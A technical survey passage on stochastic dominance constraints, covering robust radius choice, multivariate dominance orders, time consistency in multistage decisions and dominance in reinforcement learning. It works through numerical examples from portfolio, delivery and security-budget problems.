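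Peng and Delage independently studied the same kind of problem and formulated it as a multistage robust optimization problem. They too give a conservative approximation and an optimistic one, both of which reduce to linear programs under mild conditions, along with what they believe is the first exact algorithm.

### What robustness costs

Mei and colleagues tested their method on the eight-asset problem that Lakshmanan and colleagues also used, where the best portfolio without robustness returns 11.01% and the benchmark returns 10.65%. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the best possible return with a ball of radius r.

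| Radius | Optimistic bound | Portfolio found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.88% | 10.83% |
| 0.0001 | 10.78% | 10.74% |
| 0.001 | 10.78% | 10.65% |
| 0.01 | 10.78% | 10.65% |
| 0.5 | 10.69% | 10.65% |
| 1 | 10.65% | 10.65% |

At a radius of 0.0001, robustness removes between 63% and 76% of the gain over the benchmark. For radii from 0.001 to 0.01, the bounds are too far apart to show how much of the gain survives. The portfolio found at these radii beats the benchmark by at most about 0.0002 percentage points, but a better one may exist because the algorithm starts from the benchmark and used only 12 intervals.

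Multiplying the radius by 100, from 0.0001 to 0.01, hardly changes the optimistic bound. The choice of scenarios has a larger effect. At a radius of 0.0001, the bound is 11.01% with 40 scenarios, including the 22 observed years, so robustness appears not to reduce the return. With 100 scenarios, the bound falls to 10.78%. The added scenarios never occurred in the data, but the worst-case distribution can give them some probability even when the radius is tiny. Modellers should therefore examine the assumed range of returns at least as carefully as the radius.

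These returns come from the same 22 years that Mei and colleagues used to choose the portfolios, so they show how much return is given up for robustness but not how much robustness helps on new data. Peng and Delage tested on new data in resource-allocation problems. They report that, with a properly adjusted radius, their solutions have "acceptable" feasibility out of sample and still perform strictly better than the reference strategy.

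### Choosing the radius

One approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, derived radii with this property. With more than two assets, the radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of assets. With eight assets, halving the radius takes 256 times as much data. Most problems don't need a ball this large, because a decision can be safe even if the ball misses the true distribution. When only the objective is robust, a radius proportional to 1/√N can be enough to make the optimal value a safe estimate of the true one.

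A modeller can solve the problem for several radii and keep the smallest one whose solution dominates the benchmark on held-out data. But a loss too rare to appear in the fitting data will probably be missing from the held-out data too, and the test will then tend to select a radius too small to guard against it.

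## Outcomes with several dimensions

Many decisions have outcomes that one number cannot describe, such as the cost, safety and delay of a transport plan. The outcome is then a random vector. There are several ways to extend dominance to vectors, and they can give different results for the same pair of outcomes.

### Why checking each dimension is not enough

A delivery firm gives every day a score for safety and a score for punctuality, and higher scores are better. It compares two plans in two equally likely scenarios:

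| Scenario | Plan X (safety, punctuality) | Plan Y (safety, punctuality) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

Componentwise dominance compares the plans one dimension at a time. Under both plans, safety is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and so is punctuality, so each plan dominates the other in both orders. But X's total score is 0 or 4, because a bad day for safety is also a bad day for punctuality, while Y's total is always 2. A risk-averse manager who cares about the total therefore prefers Y. Componentwise dominance doesn't reflect this preference because it doesn't account for how the scores move together.

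Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2008) prove in *A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs* that checking second-order dominance separately for each component is enough when the components are independent. Their proof replaces one component of X at a time with the matching component of Y. With the other components held fixed, a risk-averse utility function of the vector is a risk-averse function of the remaining component, so no replacement can raise expected utility. The argument needs independence because otherwise replacing one component would also change how it varies with the others.

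### Dominance for every weighted sum

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2009), in *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints*, use a stronger order. X dominates Y if, for every choice of non-negative weights v₁, …, vₘ on the m dimensions,

v₁X₁ + … + vₘXₘ dominates v₁Y₁ + … + vₘYₘ in the second order.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the comparison, so we can assume they add up to 1. If punctuality has weight v and safety has weight 1 − v, Y's weighted sum is 2 − 2v or 2v, and X's is 0 or 2. Both have a mean of 1, and Y's lower value is never below X's, so Y dominates X. X does not dominate Y, because X's lower value is below Y's whenever v is strictly between 0 and 1.

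The utility functions behind this order have the form

φ(x) = ∫ u_v(v₁x₁ + … + vₘxₘ) dμ(v),

where each u_v is a risk-averse utility function and μ is a non-negative measure on the weights. A person with such a utility function adds up the dimensions at fixed exchange rates and is risk-averse about the total, or combines several such evaluations. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that in convex problems the multiplier, which was a utility function of one number for a single outcome, is now one of the functions φ. The optimality conditions keep their earlier form, with φ in place of u. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra show that linear problems with finitely many scenarios again need no strict feasibility.

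### Which weights to allow

Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra let the modeller restrict the weights to a polyhedron, a set defined by linear inequalities. A smaller set of weights imposes fewer constraints, so more decisions are feasible.

Suppose Y is the firm's current plan and X is cheaper, so the firm wants to move as large a share w of its routes to X as it can. Safety is then 2 − 2w in scenario 1 and 2w in scenario 2, while punctuality is still 0 and 2. Moving some routes makes safety more even, but safety then offsets the swings in punctuality less. The largest share w that still dominates the current plan depends on the weights the firm allows:

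| Allowed weights | Largest w |
|---|---|
| Only safety counts | 1 |
| Safety counts at least three times as much as punctuality | 2/3 |
| Safety counts at least twice as much | 1/2 |
| Safety counts at least as much | 0 |
| All non-negative weights | 0 |

For example, when safety counts twice as much, the current plan's weighted sum is 2/3 or 4/3. With w = 1/2, safety is always 1 and the weighted sum is again 2/3 or 4/3. Any larger w lowers the worst weighted sum below 2/3.

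If each unit of w saves the firm 1, a valid multiplier for this row of the table is

φ = −1.5 · max(1 − (2/3 · safety + 1/3 · punctuality), 0).

The shadow price is positive only at the weights 2/3 and 1/3, which are at the edge of the allowed set. The chosen plan therefore depends on the allowed weights that favor punctuality most, even if none of the firm's managers would choose them.

A set of weights amounts to a range of exchange rates between dimensions. If safety must count at least twice as much as punctuality, a certain gain of 1 in safety makes up for a certain loss of up to 2 in punctuality, but no gain in punctuality makes up for a loss in safety. If the set contains all non-negative weights, no gain in one dimension makes up for a lower mean in another. *Optimization with multivariate conditional value-at-risk constraints* (Noyan and Rudolf, 2012) suggests using a set of weights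 when several decision-makers cannot agree on a single weighting. The set can then represent the range of their views.

Units also matter once the weights are restricted. When all non-negative weights are allowed, measuring delay in hours instead of minutes leaves the constraint unchanged, because another weight in the set compensates. A restricted set may not contain that weight, so the modeller must convert the set's limits along with the data.

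### The full multivariate order

Requiring dominance for all non-negative weights still leaves out some reasonable preferences. Suppose a customer judges the firm by the lower of its two scores. That score is 0 or 2 under X, with a mean of 1, but always 0 under Y. This customer prefers X, although Y dominates X for every weighted sum. The lower of two scores is a concave, nondecreasing function of both, but it is not one of the functions φ.

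In the full second-order relation, X dominates Y if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every concave nondecreasing function of the whole vector. Neither delivery plan dominates the other in this order, because the customer prefers X and the manager who cares about the total prefers Y.

The full order is stricter than the weighted-sum order but easier to compute with. Armbruster and Luedtke (2015), in *Models and formulations for multivariate dominance-constrained stochastic programs*, express the second-order version with linear constraints and the first-order version with mixed-integer ones. Strassen's theorem also holds for vectors, so Luedtke's compact constraints carry over with small changes. Each scenario's outcome must now be at least the average of its assigned benchmark vectors in every dimension. Vectors also have no natural order from worst to best, so the constraints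 fix the probability of each benchmark vector y_j separately instead of limiting cumulative totals:

p_1 π_1j + … + p_N π_Nj = q_j for every j,

where π_ij is the fraction of scenario i assigned to y_j, p_i is the scenario's probability and q_j is the probability of y_j. With 500 scenarios, 500 benchmark vectors and five dimensions, there are 250,000 variables and 3,500 constraints. Plan X fails against Y because its outcome (0, 0) would have to be at least some average of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every such average has a total of 2.

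For first-order dominance, scenario i can be linked to y_j only if x_i is at least y_j in every dimension, and binary variables mark the permitted links. Binary variables are unnecessary when only comparing two given distributions. *First-order dominance* (2017) treats this comparison as a transportation problem, which moves probability from one distribution to the other, and gives a linear-time algorithm for two dimensions. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses couplings to build a statistical test of almost dominance and applies it to language models scored on several metrics, so that the comparison accounts for how the metrics depend on each other.

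### Finding the worst weights

With the weighted-sum order, a solver must check whether any allowed weights violate the constraint. The expected shortfalls of the decision and the benchmark are both convex functions of the weights, but their difference, the excess, need not be convex or concave, so it can have several local maxima.

Suppose the benchmark always scores 1 on both safety and punctuality. A new plan scores 2 for safety and 0.5 for punctuality in one scenario, and 0 and 1.5 in another, equally likely scenario. If punctuality has weight v and safety has weight 1 − v, the plan's expected shortfall below a threshold of 1 exceeds the benchmark's by (1 − 1.5v)/2 for v up to 2/3 and by (1.5v − 1)/2 for larger v. A search for the largest excess that starts at v = 0.8 and only moves uphill ends at v = 1, where the excess is 0.25, and does not find the larger excess of 0.5 at v = 0.

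Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra prove that with finitely many scenarios it is enough to check a finite list of weights, which depends only on the benchmark and the allowed set. The reason is the same as for thresholds. As long as the ranking of the benchmark's outcomes stays the same, the benchmark's expected shortfall at each of these outcomes is linear in the weights, while the decision's is convex. The worst weights therefore lie at a corner of the allowed set or at a point where benchmark outcomes tie. For the two delivery plans, Y's outcomes tie at equal weights, and X's expected shortfall exceeds Y's by the most there.

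This list is often too long to write out. With 500 benchmark outcomes there can be about 125,000 ties in two dimensions, 21 million in three and 250 billion in five. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra's algorithm therefore adds weights only when it needs them:

1. Start with one weight vector and one benchmark outcome, which together give a threshold.
2. Find the best decision that meets the shortfall limits collected so far. This is a linear program.
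3. For each benchmark outcome, search for the weights at which the decision's expected shortfall below that outcome's weighted sum exceeds the benchmark's by the most.
4. If there is no excess anywhere, stop, because the decision is optimal. Otherwise add the limits for the weights found and return to step 2.

The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds because the list of weights is finite. Step 3 takes the most computation because it solves a mixed-integer program for each benchmark outcome, with a binary variable for each scenario that indicates whether the decision falls short in that scenario. With 500 scenarios and 500 benchmark outcomes, a full check requires solving 500 programs with 500 binary variables each. *Two-stage Stochastic Programming under Multivariate Risk Constraints* (2017) uses a similar method of adding weight vectors to design a humanitarian relief network.

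Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra illustrate the constraint with a small problem that has two products and three resource limits. Without uncertainty, the best objective value is 180. They then make two of the limits and some of the resource needs uncertain, and require resource use to stochastically dominate the limits under every non-negative weighting. The solution becomes 28.18 units of one product and 34.55 of the other, with an objective value of 153.64. The paper prints 153.44, which does not match its solution. Making the limits more uncertain raises the optimal value, because the limits are the benchmark and a riskier benchmark is easier to dominate.

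### How large a problem can be solved

Meskarian, Fliege and Xu (2014), in *Stochastic Programming with Multivariate Second Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, extend the method of Sun and colleagues to vector outcomes. They replace the constraint with an exact penalty on its largest violation over all weights and thresholds. They solve the penalized problem with the level-function method and also test a cutting-plane method that adds one cut per round.

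In their tests, a planner divides a budget among 50 or 100 projects with uncertain rewards on three or five objectives. The benchmark is the reward from splitting the budget equally, lowered by 10% of its mean so that the constraint is not too strict. The table gives average times in seconds over five problems, next to the times for Armbruster and Luedtke's linear program.

| Objectives | Projects | Scenarios | Level function | Single cut | Linear program |
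|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 2.4 | 24 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 | 47 | 739 | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 118 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 98 | over 1,800 | 106 |

The linear program is much faster at 100 scenarios and somewhat slower at 500, but it enforces the stricter full order, so the two methods are not solving the same problem. If a modeller can accept the stricter constraint, standard software solves the linear program in under two minutes at this size, with no search for the worst weights.

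Meskarian and colleagues also built a portfolio from 136 stocks in the FTSE 100, Nasdaq 100 and Dow Jones indices. The outcome has three dimensions, one for the return from each index's stocks. They fitted the portfolio to 100 daily returns and tested it on the next 200. It held six stocks, as did the Markowitz portfolio they fitted for comparison. Its average return was 0.034, against 0.032 for the Markowitz portfolio. They also compared Sortino ratios, which divide the excess return over a required return by the downside risk. At the end of the test, the ratio was 0.39 against 0.13 for the Markowitz portfolio when the required return came from the benchmark. The gap was smaller with a risk-free rate, at 0.075 against 0.064.

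The Markowitz portfolio has the better CVaR, 0.018 against 0.014, because a higher value is better under the paper's own formula. The paper, however, also counts the lower value in favour of the constrained portfolio. With mixed results from a single test period, the study gives little reason to prefer the multivariate constraint for portfolios.

### Weights in a security budget

The choice of weights matters more when the dimensions have no common unit. *Risk-adjusted budget allocation models with application in homeland security* (Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, 2011) studies how to divide a security budget when the decision-maker's weights are uncertain. In this case, which Noyan and Rudolf describe in detail, the budget goes to ten American urban areas, and four criteria measure each area's share of the risk: property losses, fatalities, air departures and daily bridge traffic. The penalty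 on each criterion is the total amount by which areas receive less than their share of the risk. The penalties must compare favourably with those of two benchmarks, the government's average past allocation and one based on a report from the research organisation RAND.

In Noyan and Rudolf's base case, the four weights add up to 1 and each is at least 1/6, so the largest possible weight is 1/2. A percentage point of misallocation measured by fatalities therefore counts between one third and three times as much as a point measured by bridge traffic. An official who thinks fatalities matter ten times as much as bridge traffic gets no guarantee that the new allocation is at least as good as the benchmarks. Lowering the minimum weight to zero would cover this official, but it would also cover someone who cares only about bridge traffic, and fewer allocations would satisfy the constraint. A better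 set would allow high weights on fatalities but not on traffic.

According to Noyan and Rudolf, Hu and colleagues had to add a tolerance to make their dominance constraints feasible. Each benchmark allocation would satisfy its own constraint, but a single allocation has to dominate both. Noyan and Rudolf instead require the weighted sums to match the benchmarks' CVaR only at chosen levels. This relaxes the comparison of the distributions but lets the planner keep a wide range of weights. Narrowing the set of weights would keep the full comparison but exclude some people's priorities.

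## Decisions made in stages

The weighted sums in the last section can also describe rewards that arrive over time, with one dimension for each period. But an investor who sees the first reward before making the second decision may no longer want to follow the original plan. The effect of a dominance constraint therefore depends on which outcomes it covers and when they are assessed. It can apply to the final total or to each period's outcome, both as seen from the start, or to the outcomes still possible at each later point, given what has already happened.

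### A two-step example

The first reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. After seeing it, the investor takes either 1 for certain or a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The total must dominate, in the second order, a benchmark that pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the investor maximizes the mean total. There are four plans:

| Plan | Equally likely totals | Mean | Dominates the benchmark |
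|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Gamble only after the 2 | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Gamble only after the 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 2.25 | No |
| Always gamble | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 2.5 | No |

The benchmark never pays less than 1, so gambling with any positive probability after the 0 violates the constraint. Under the best plan, the investor gambles only after the 2. The options are the same after either reward, but the best choice depends on which reward came first. An investor who forgot the first reward would have to take the certain 1 in both cases, for a mean of 2.

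Suppose the first reward is 0 and the investor solves the problem again with the same benchmark. Neither action meets the constraint, because taking 1 gives a total of 1, which is below the benchmark's mean of 1.5, and the gamble can leave a total of 0. The relaxation of Dentcheva and Yi, which penalizes the distance to the nearest dominating distribution, does not lead the investor back to the original plan. That distance is 0.5 for both actions, so the investor chooses the one with the higher mean, which is the gamble. An investor who does this follows the last plan in the table, which ends with nothing a quarter of the time.

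### What time consistency means

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, call a sequence of problems time consistent if the strategies that are optimal at the start remain optimal in every later problem. Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, call a policy time consistent if and only if the decision-maker will carry out the planned decisions. The investor's plan meets neither definition.

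These definitions depend on which problem the investor solves later. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the underlying principle "rather vague" for this reason. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, therefore define consistency relative to a chosen system of preferences for the later stages. Suppose the investor's total must dominate a guaranteed 1 if the first reward is 0, and a guaranteed 2 if it is 2. Solving again after the first reward gives the original plan in both cases.

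Other risk constraints can lead to stranger decisions over time. In an example from *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015), the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then adds 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. The other adds 20 after the 0 and 10 after the 10, so its total is always 20. If the variance of the total must be below 25, only the second policy is allowed, which avoids variance by costing 10 more when the first stage costs 0. A dominance constraint that allows the second policy also allows the first, because the first never costs more.

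Chow and Pavone also show that a limit on conditional value-at-risk can reject a plan at the start that would meet the limit after every first-stage outcome. Suppose the average of the worst half of outcomes must be at least 0. In one state the outcome is −1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 1, and in another it is −2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 2. The average is exactly 0 in each state. But if the two states are equally likely, it is −0.25 at the start, because the worst half of all outcomes contains the losses of both states and only gains of 1 to offset them. A constraint requiring dominance over a fixed benchmark can't reject a plan at the start that meets it after every first-stage outcome, because the expected shortfall below any threshold at the start is the average of the later ones. However, a plan can meet the dominance constraint at the start and violate it later.

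### Constraints on sequences of rewards

A constraint on each stage needs a benchmark for each stage. Suppose the investor's benchmark pays 0 or 1 with equal probability in the first period and 1 for certain in the second, so its total is still 1 or 2. If each reward must dominate the benchmark's reward in the same period, the second reward can never be below 1. This rules out the gamble even after a first reward of 2, and the mean falls to 2. If the constraint applies instead to the running total at each stage, the best plan is again to gamble only after a first reward of 2.

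*Stochastic dynamic optimization with discounted stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2008) compares whole sequences of rewards. For every discount sequence in a chosen family, the discounted sum of the rewards must dominate that of the benchmark. The discount sequences play the same role as the weights in the multivariate order. For example, a plan with rewards of 0 and then 3 has a higher total than a benchmark with rewards of 1 and then 1. With a discount factor of 0.4, however, the plan is worth 1.2 and the benchmark 1.4. If the family contains this factor, the plan violates the constraint because its reward comes too late.

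In convex problems, the constraint again implies utility functions. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński also prove that some random discount sequence turns the problem into maximizing an expected value. The implied utility functions are steeper at low totals, so this sequence gives a reward more weight in scenarios that end with a low total. For the investor, gambling only after a first reward of 2 satisfies the discounted constraint for every discount factor from 0 to 1. But after a first reward of 0, neither action satisfies it, so this constraint is not time consistent here either.

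### Comparing again after each history

Dentcheva, Ye and Yi (2022), in *Risk-averse sequential decision problems with time-consistent stochastic dominance constraints*, impose the constraint conditionally, so that the comparison at each stage uses only what can still happen. They derive an optimality condition for a special case, relate the constraint to expected utility and propose a numerical method. Consigli, Dentcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Asset liability management under sequential stochastic dominance constraints*, write the comparison as follows. After every history up to time t,

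xₜ + Xₜ₊₁ + Eₜ₊₁[later rewards of X] must dominate yₜ + Yₜ₊₁ + Eₜ₊₁[later rewards of Y].

Here xₜ and yₜ are the rewards that the plan and the benchmark have already collected, Xₜ₊₁ and Yₜ₊₁ are their next rewards, and Eₜ₊₁ is the mean given what the decision-maker will know at time t + 1.

The benchmark also has a history, so it matters in which outcomes its reward is high. Suppose its first reward is 0 when the investor gets 0, and 1 when the investor gets 2. The table compares the constraints. In its last row, the benchmark's two possible first rewards are swapped.

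| Where the constraint applies | Best plan | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Final total | Gamble only after the 2 | 2.25 |
| Each reward separately | Never gamble | 2 |
| After each history | Gamble only after the 2 | 2.25 |
| After each history, benchmark's first rewards swapped | None | – |

In the third row, the investor's total must dominate a guaranteed 1 after the 0 and a guaranteed 2 after the 2, so the best plan is time consistent. In the last row, the benchmark's total is 2 when the investor gets 0, and neither action can reach 2. The swap doesn't affect the first two rows, because those constraints depend only on the benchmark's distribution. Consigli and colleagues show that, in general, a stage-by-stage comparison of distributions does not imply the conditional one. They also list several earlier portfolio and asset-liability management models that use the stage-by-stage version. *Multiperiod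 interval-based stochastic dominance with application to dynamic portfolios* studies both versions for a related form of dominance.

Consigli and colleagues also prove that imposing the second-order constraint at the second-to-last stage is enough to guarantee it at every earlier stage. If the plan dominates the benchmark at the second-to-last stage, its mean total is at least as high after each history. One stage earlier, the formula replaces the final rewards with their means, so the plan's value is at least as large as the benchmark's in every scenario, and the plan dominates there too. The same argument works backwards to the start. But the constraint is strict, because the plan's projected total may not be lower than the benchmark's after any history that reaches the second-to-last stage.

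Consigli and colleagues apply their model to an insurer that wants to minimize its initial capital and its risk from debt and investments. At each node in the second-to-last stage of a scenario tree, the value of the assets one stage later must dominate a fraction φ of the liabilities, where φ = 1 means full funding. They acknowledge that the funding can still worsen in some scenarios. The objective applies a risk measure one stage at a time so that it is time consistent too.

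Each of these constraints involves only one node and its successors, so a solver can handle the nodes separately. It starts with a guess for the holdings, solves the problems at the end of the tree, and uses the solutions to build lower bounds on later costs that are linear in the earlier holdings. The problem one stage earlier includes these bounds and adds cuts on sets of successors wherever the dominance constraint fails. The solver repeats this with updated holdings. A constraint on the final total would link all the scenarios. With ten branches at each of four stages, that constraint covers 10,000 outcomes, and the standard linear program needs up to 100 million shortfall variables. The conditional version has 1,000 constraints with ten outcomes each, and needs at most 100,000 of these variables.

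### Constraints on recourse costs

In a two-stage problem, the planner makes a decision, learns what has happened, and then reacts at the lowest possible cost, called the recourse cost. In *Stochastic programs with first-order dominance constraints induced by mixed-integer linear recourse*, Gollmer, Neise and Schultz (2008) require the total cost to be no more likely than a benchmark cost to exceed any given level, where the reaction can include yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a utility installs x units of capacity at a cost of 1 each. Demand then turns out to be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the utility can cover any shortage by starting a reserve generator for 2.5. If the benchmark cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, the first-order constraint allows x from 1 to 1.5. It rules out x = 3, where the cost is always 3, because the benchmark cost is 2 half the time. The second-order constraint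 also allows x = 3 and x from 0 to 0.5. The allowed values still have gaps between them because starting the generator costs the same however small the shortage is. With finitely many scenarios, the problem becomes a large mixed-integer program with one block per scenario, linked only by the rows for the dominance constraint, and Gollmer, Neise and Schultz solve it by decomposition.

In this example, solving again after demand is known changes nothing, because the cheapest reaction is best for both the objective and the constraint. The two-step example had a conflict because its second decision was a choice between a certain reward and a risk. In *Relations between risk-averse models in extended two-stage stochastic optimization*, Dentcheva studies convex problems that impose dominance constraints on the recourse time-consistently, and relates them to models with utility functions and coherent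 risk measures. In *On time stochastic dominance induced by mixed integer-linear recourse*, Escudero, Garín and colleagues (2016) extend recourse constraints to several stages, using a mixture of the first- and second-order versions. The extra variables and constraints make it unrealistic to solve even medium-sized problems directly.

### Enlarging the state

Carpentier and colleagues' 2010 paper shows that adding a probability constraint on the final state destroys time consistency, and that replacing the usual state with its probability distribution restores it. The investor then chooses the actions for both possible first rewards together, even after one of them has occurred. This makes the plan optimal again, but a distribution is usually too large for dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from the last stage.

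Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, use a smaller state. They add the constraint's current limit to the usual state. The decision-maker chooses how the limit changes with each random event, as long as the average change is zero. Their result assumes random events are independent from stage to stage and take finitely many values. It covers dominance over a benchmark with finitely many values, since each limit on an expected shortfall is a constraint on a mean, but the usual state must then include the reward collected so far.

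For the investor, the limits on the expected shortfall below 1 and 2 are:

| | Below 1 | Below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1/2 |
| After the 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the 2 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on expected shortfall below 2 rises by 1/2 after bad luck and falls by 1/2 after good luck. Taking 1 for certain meets the limits in the second row, but the gamble does not, because its expected shortfall below 1 is 1/2. Both actions meet the limits in the third row, and the gamble has the higher mean. Solving again therefore reproduces the plan. The new limits are the shortfalls of a certain 1 and a certain 2, the conditional benchmarks in the third row of the earlier table. A conditional constraint fixes this division of the benchmark in advance, while with the enlarged state the optimization determines it.

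The state needs one extra number, the remaining limit, for each benchmark value. If a solver tracks ten possible levels of each limit, a benchmark with 20 values gives 10²⁰ combinations of levels. Chow and Pavone also add a remaining risk limit to the state, but only one, for constraints on risk measures that apply one stage at a time.

The investor can also replace the constraint with its multiplier u and maximize the expected value of x + u(x), where x is the total reward. In the example, u(x) = −2·max(1 − x, 0) is a valid multiplier. After a first reward of 0, the certain 1 has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.5, so the investor takes the certain 1. After a first reward of 2, the values are 3 and 3.5, so the investor gambles. This follows the plan without tracking any limits, but the investor must remember the first reward and keep using the same u.

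### Whether a plan has to be time consistent

Chow and Pavone call time consistency an "essential requirement" for rational decisions. The best argument for this view is that a plan produces its promised distribution of outcomes only if the investor follows its later steps. If the investor will gamble after receiving the 0, the plan never guaranteed a total of at least 1. Consigli and colleagues add that a comparison should leave out events that can no longer happen. For example, an investor who has received 0 gains nothing from the good totals that would have followed a 2.

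But the plan fails after the 0 partly because the investor again requires the total to dominate the whole benchmark, which is stricter than the original constraint. The benchmark itself ends at 1 half the time, and the 0 is the plan's share of those bad outcomes. The conditional constraint avoids this problem, but it needs a benchmark for every history, and if a benchmark pays well at the wrong time, no plan satisfies the constraint.

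Committing to a plan at the start is therefore reasonable if the decision-maker cares about the distribution across all first-stage outcomes and something ensures that the plan is followed. A program that executes a fixed policy many times can satisfy both conditions. The case for committing is weaker if a new manager can revise the plan, or if someone else judges the position partway through. When a regulator checks a pension fund every year, its managers can't excuse a shortfall by showing that it was an acceptable risk when they made the plan.

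## Dominance and Bellman's equation in reinforcement learning

An agent that commits to a policy at the start still has to find that policy, and most reinforcement learning methods do this with Bellman's equation, which splits a long decision problem into one choice per state. This works when the goal is to maximize the mean return. It generally fails with dominance, because actions that each look acceptable in their own state can combine into a policy that another policy dominates.

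### From mean returns to return distributions

For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the mean return from state s. Bellman's equation is

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)],

where R is the next reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent picks in each state the action that maximizes the right-hand side. This is safe because a continuation with a higher mean from S′ never lowers the mean from s.

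The distributional Bellman equation keeps the whole distribution of the return G(s):

G(s) has the same distribution as R + γG(S′).

The agent mixes the return distributions of the possible next states, scales the result by γ and shifts it by the reward. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and then leads to one of two states with equal probability. The return from the first is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the return from the second is always 1. The mixture is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With γ = 0.9, the return from the original state is 1, 1.9 or 2.8 with the same probabilities.

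All three operations preserve dominance. For a reward r,

P(r + γG ≤ t) = P(G ≤ (t − r)/γ) and E[max(t − r − γG, 0)] = γ · E[max((t − r)/γ − G, 0)].

If a return G dominates another return, the inequality between them holds at every threshold, including (t − r)/γ, and averaging over next states preserves it. A better distribution in a later state therefore never makes an earlier state worse, for either order of dominance. If every state has an action whose return dominates the returns of all other actions, backward induction finds a policy that dominates every other policy.

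An agent can also improve safely on a reference policy by departing from it only in states where taking a new action and then following the reference gives a return that dominates the reference's return from that state. The resulting policy's return dominates the reference's from every state.

### Undominated actions can make a dominated policy

Dominance cannot rank every pair of distributions, so a state may have no best action. Suppose outcomes are 0, 1 or 2. The agent lands in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then chooses one of two actions.

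| State | Action | P(outcome ≤ 0) | P(outcome ≤ 1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

B is less likely than A to give 0, but A is more likely to give 2, so neither dominates in the first order. C and D are also incomparable, since C never gives 0 and D often gives 2. Seen from the start, the four policies are:

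| Policy | P(outcome ≤ 0) | P(outcome ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A and D | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.80 |
| B and D | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The pair B and D dominates the pair A and C, so an agent that accepts any undominated action in each state can end up with a dominated policy. The cautious improvement method also fails if the reference policy takes A and C. Neither B nor D dominates the action it would replace, so the agent never finds the better pair.

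B does dominate A in the second order, but the problem returns with slightly different numbers. Let A pay 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, let B pay 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 2, let C pay 1 for certain, and let D pay 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Neither state has a dominant action. But choosing A and C gives expected shortfalls of 0.2 below 1 and 0.9 below 2, while choosing B and D gives 0.05 and 0.7, so the second policy dominates the first.

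The problem comes from judging the two states by different standards. In the original example, someone prefers A to B only if the step from 1 to 2 is worth at least five times as much as the step from 0 to 1. They prefer C to D only if the step from 0 to 1 is worth at least five times as much as the step from 1 to 2. No one who prefers more to less can have both preferences, yet each is compatible with dominance in its own state.

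One remedy is to keep every undominated distribution in each state and postpone the choice. Discarding the dominated ones is safe, because replacing one with a distribution that dominates it never makes an earlier state worse. But the sets can grow very quickly. If an action leads to ten possible states with two undominated distributions each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to compare. If none of them dominates another, a state one step earlier with ten such successors has about 10³⁰ combinations. The agent must also remember which distribution it is aiming for, since the right action in a state can depend on the combination chosen earlier.

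A constraint with a benchmark needs much less, because the same multiplier applies in every state. Suppose the benchmark's outcome is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.02, 0.73 and 0.25. None of the four policies dominates it in the first order, but the agent can also randomize. If it always takes B in state 1 and takes D 40% of the time in state 2, the probability of 0 is 0.02 and the probability of at most 1 is 0.70. The mean is 1.28, the highest that the constraint allows. The multiplier is a bonus of 4 for any outcome of at least 1. With the bonus, A scores 3, B scores 5.4, and C and D both score 5. The agent therefore takes B in state 1 and is indifferent between C and D in state 2, so it is willing to randomize there.

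### What dynamic programming can optimize

The agent could instead replace the distribution with a single score and maximize that in each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which scores allow this. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and they let the agent track the full distribution of the return for the actions it has chosen. The only continuous scores that this procedure optimizes exactly in every such problem are the mean and the exponential utilities

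(1/λ) · log E[exp(λG)],

or scores that rank distributions in the same way. Negative values of λ are risk-averse, and the score approaches the mean as λ approaches 0.

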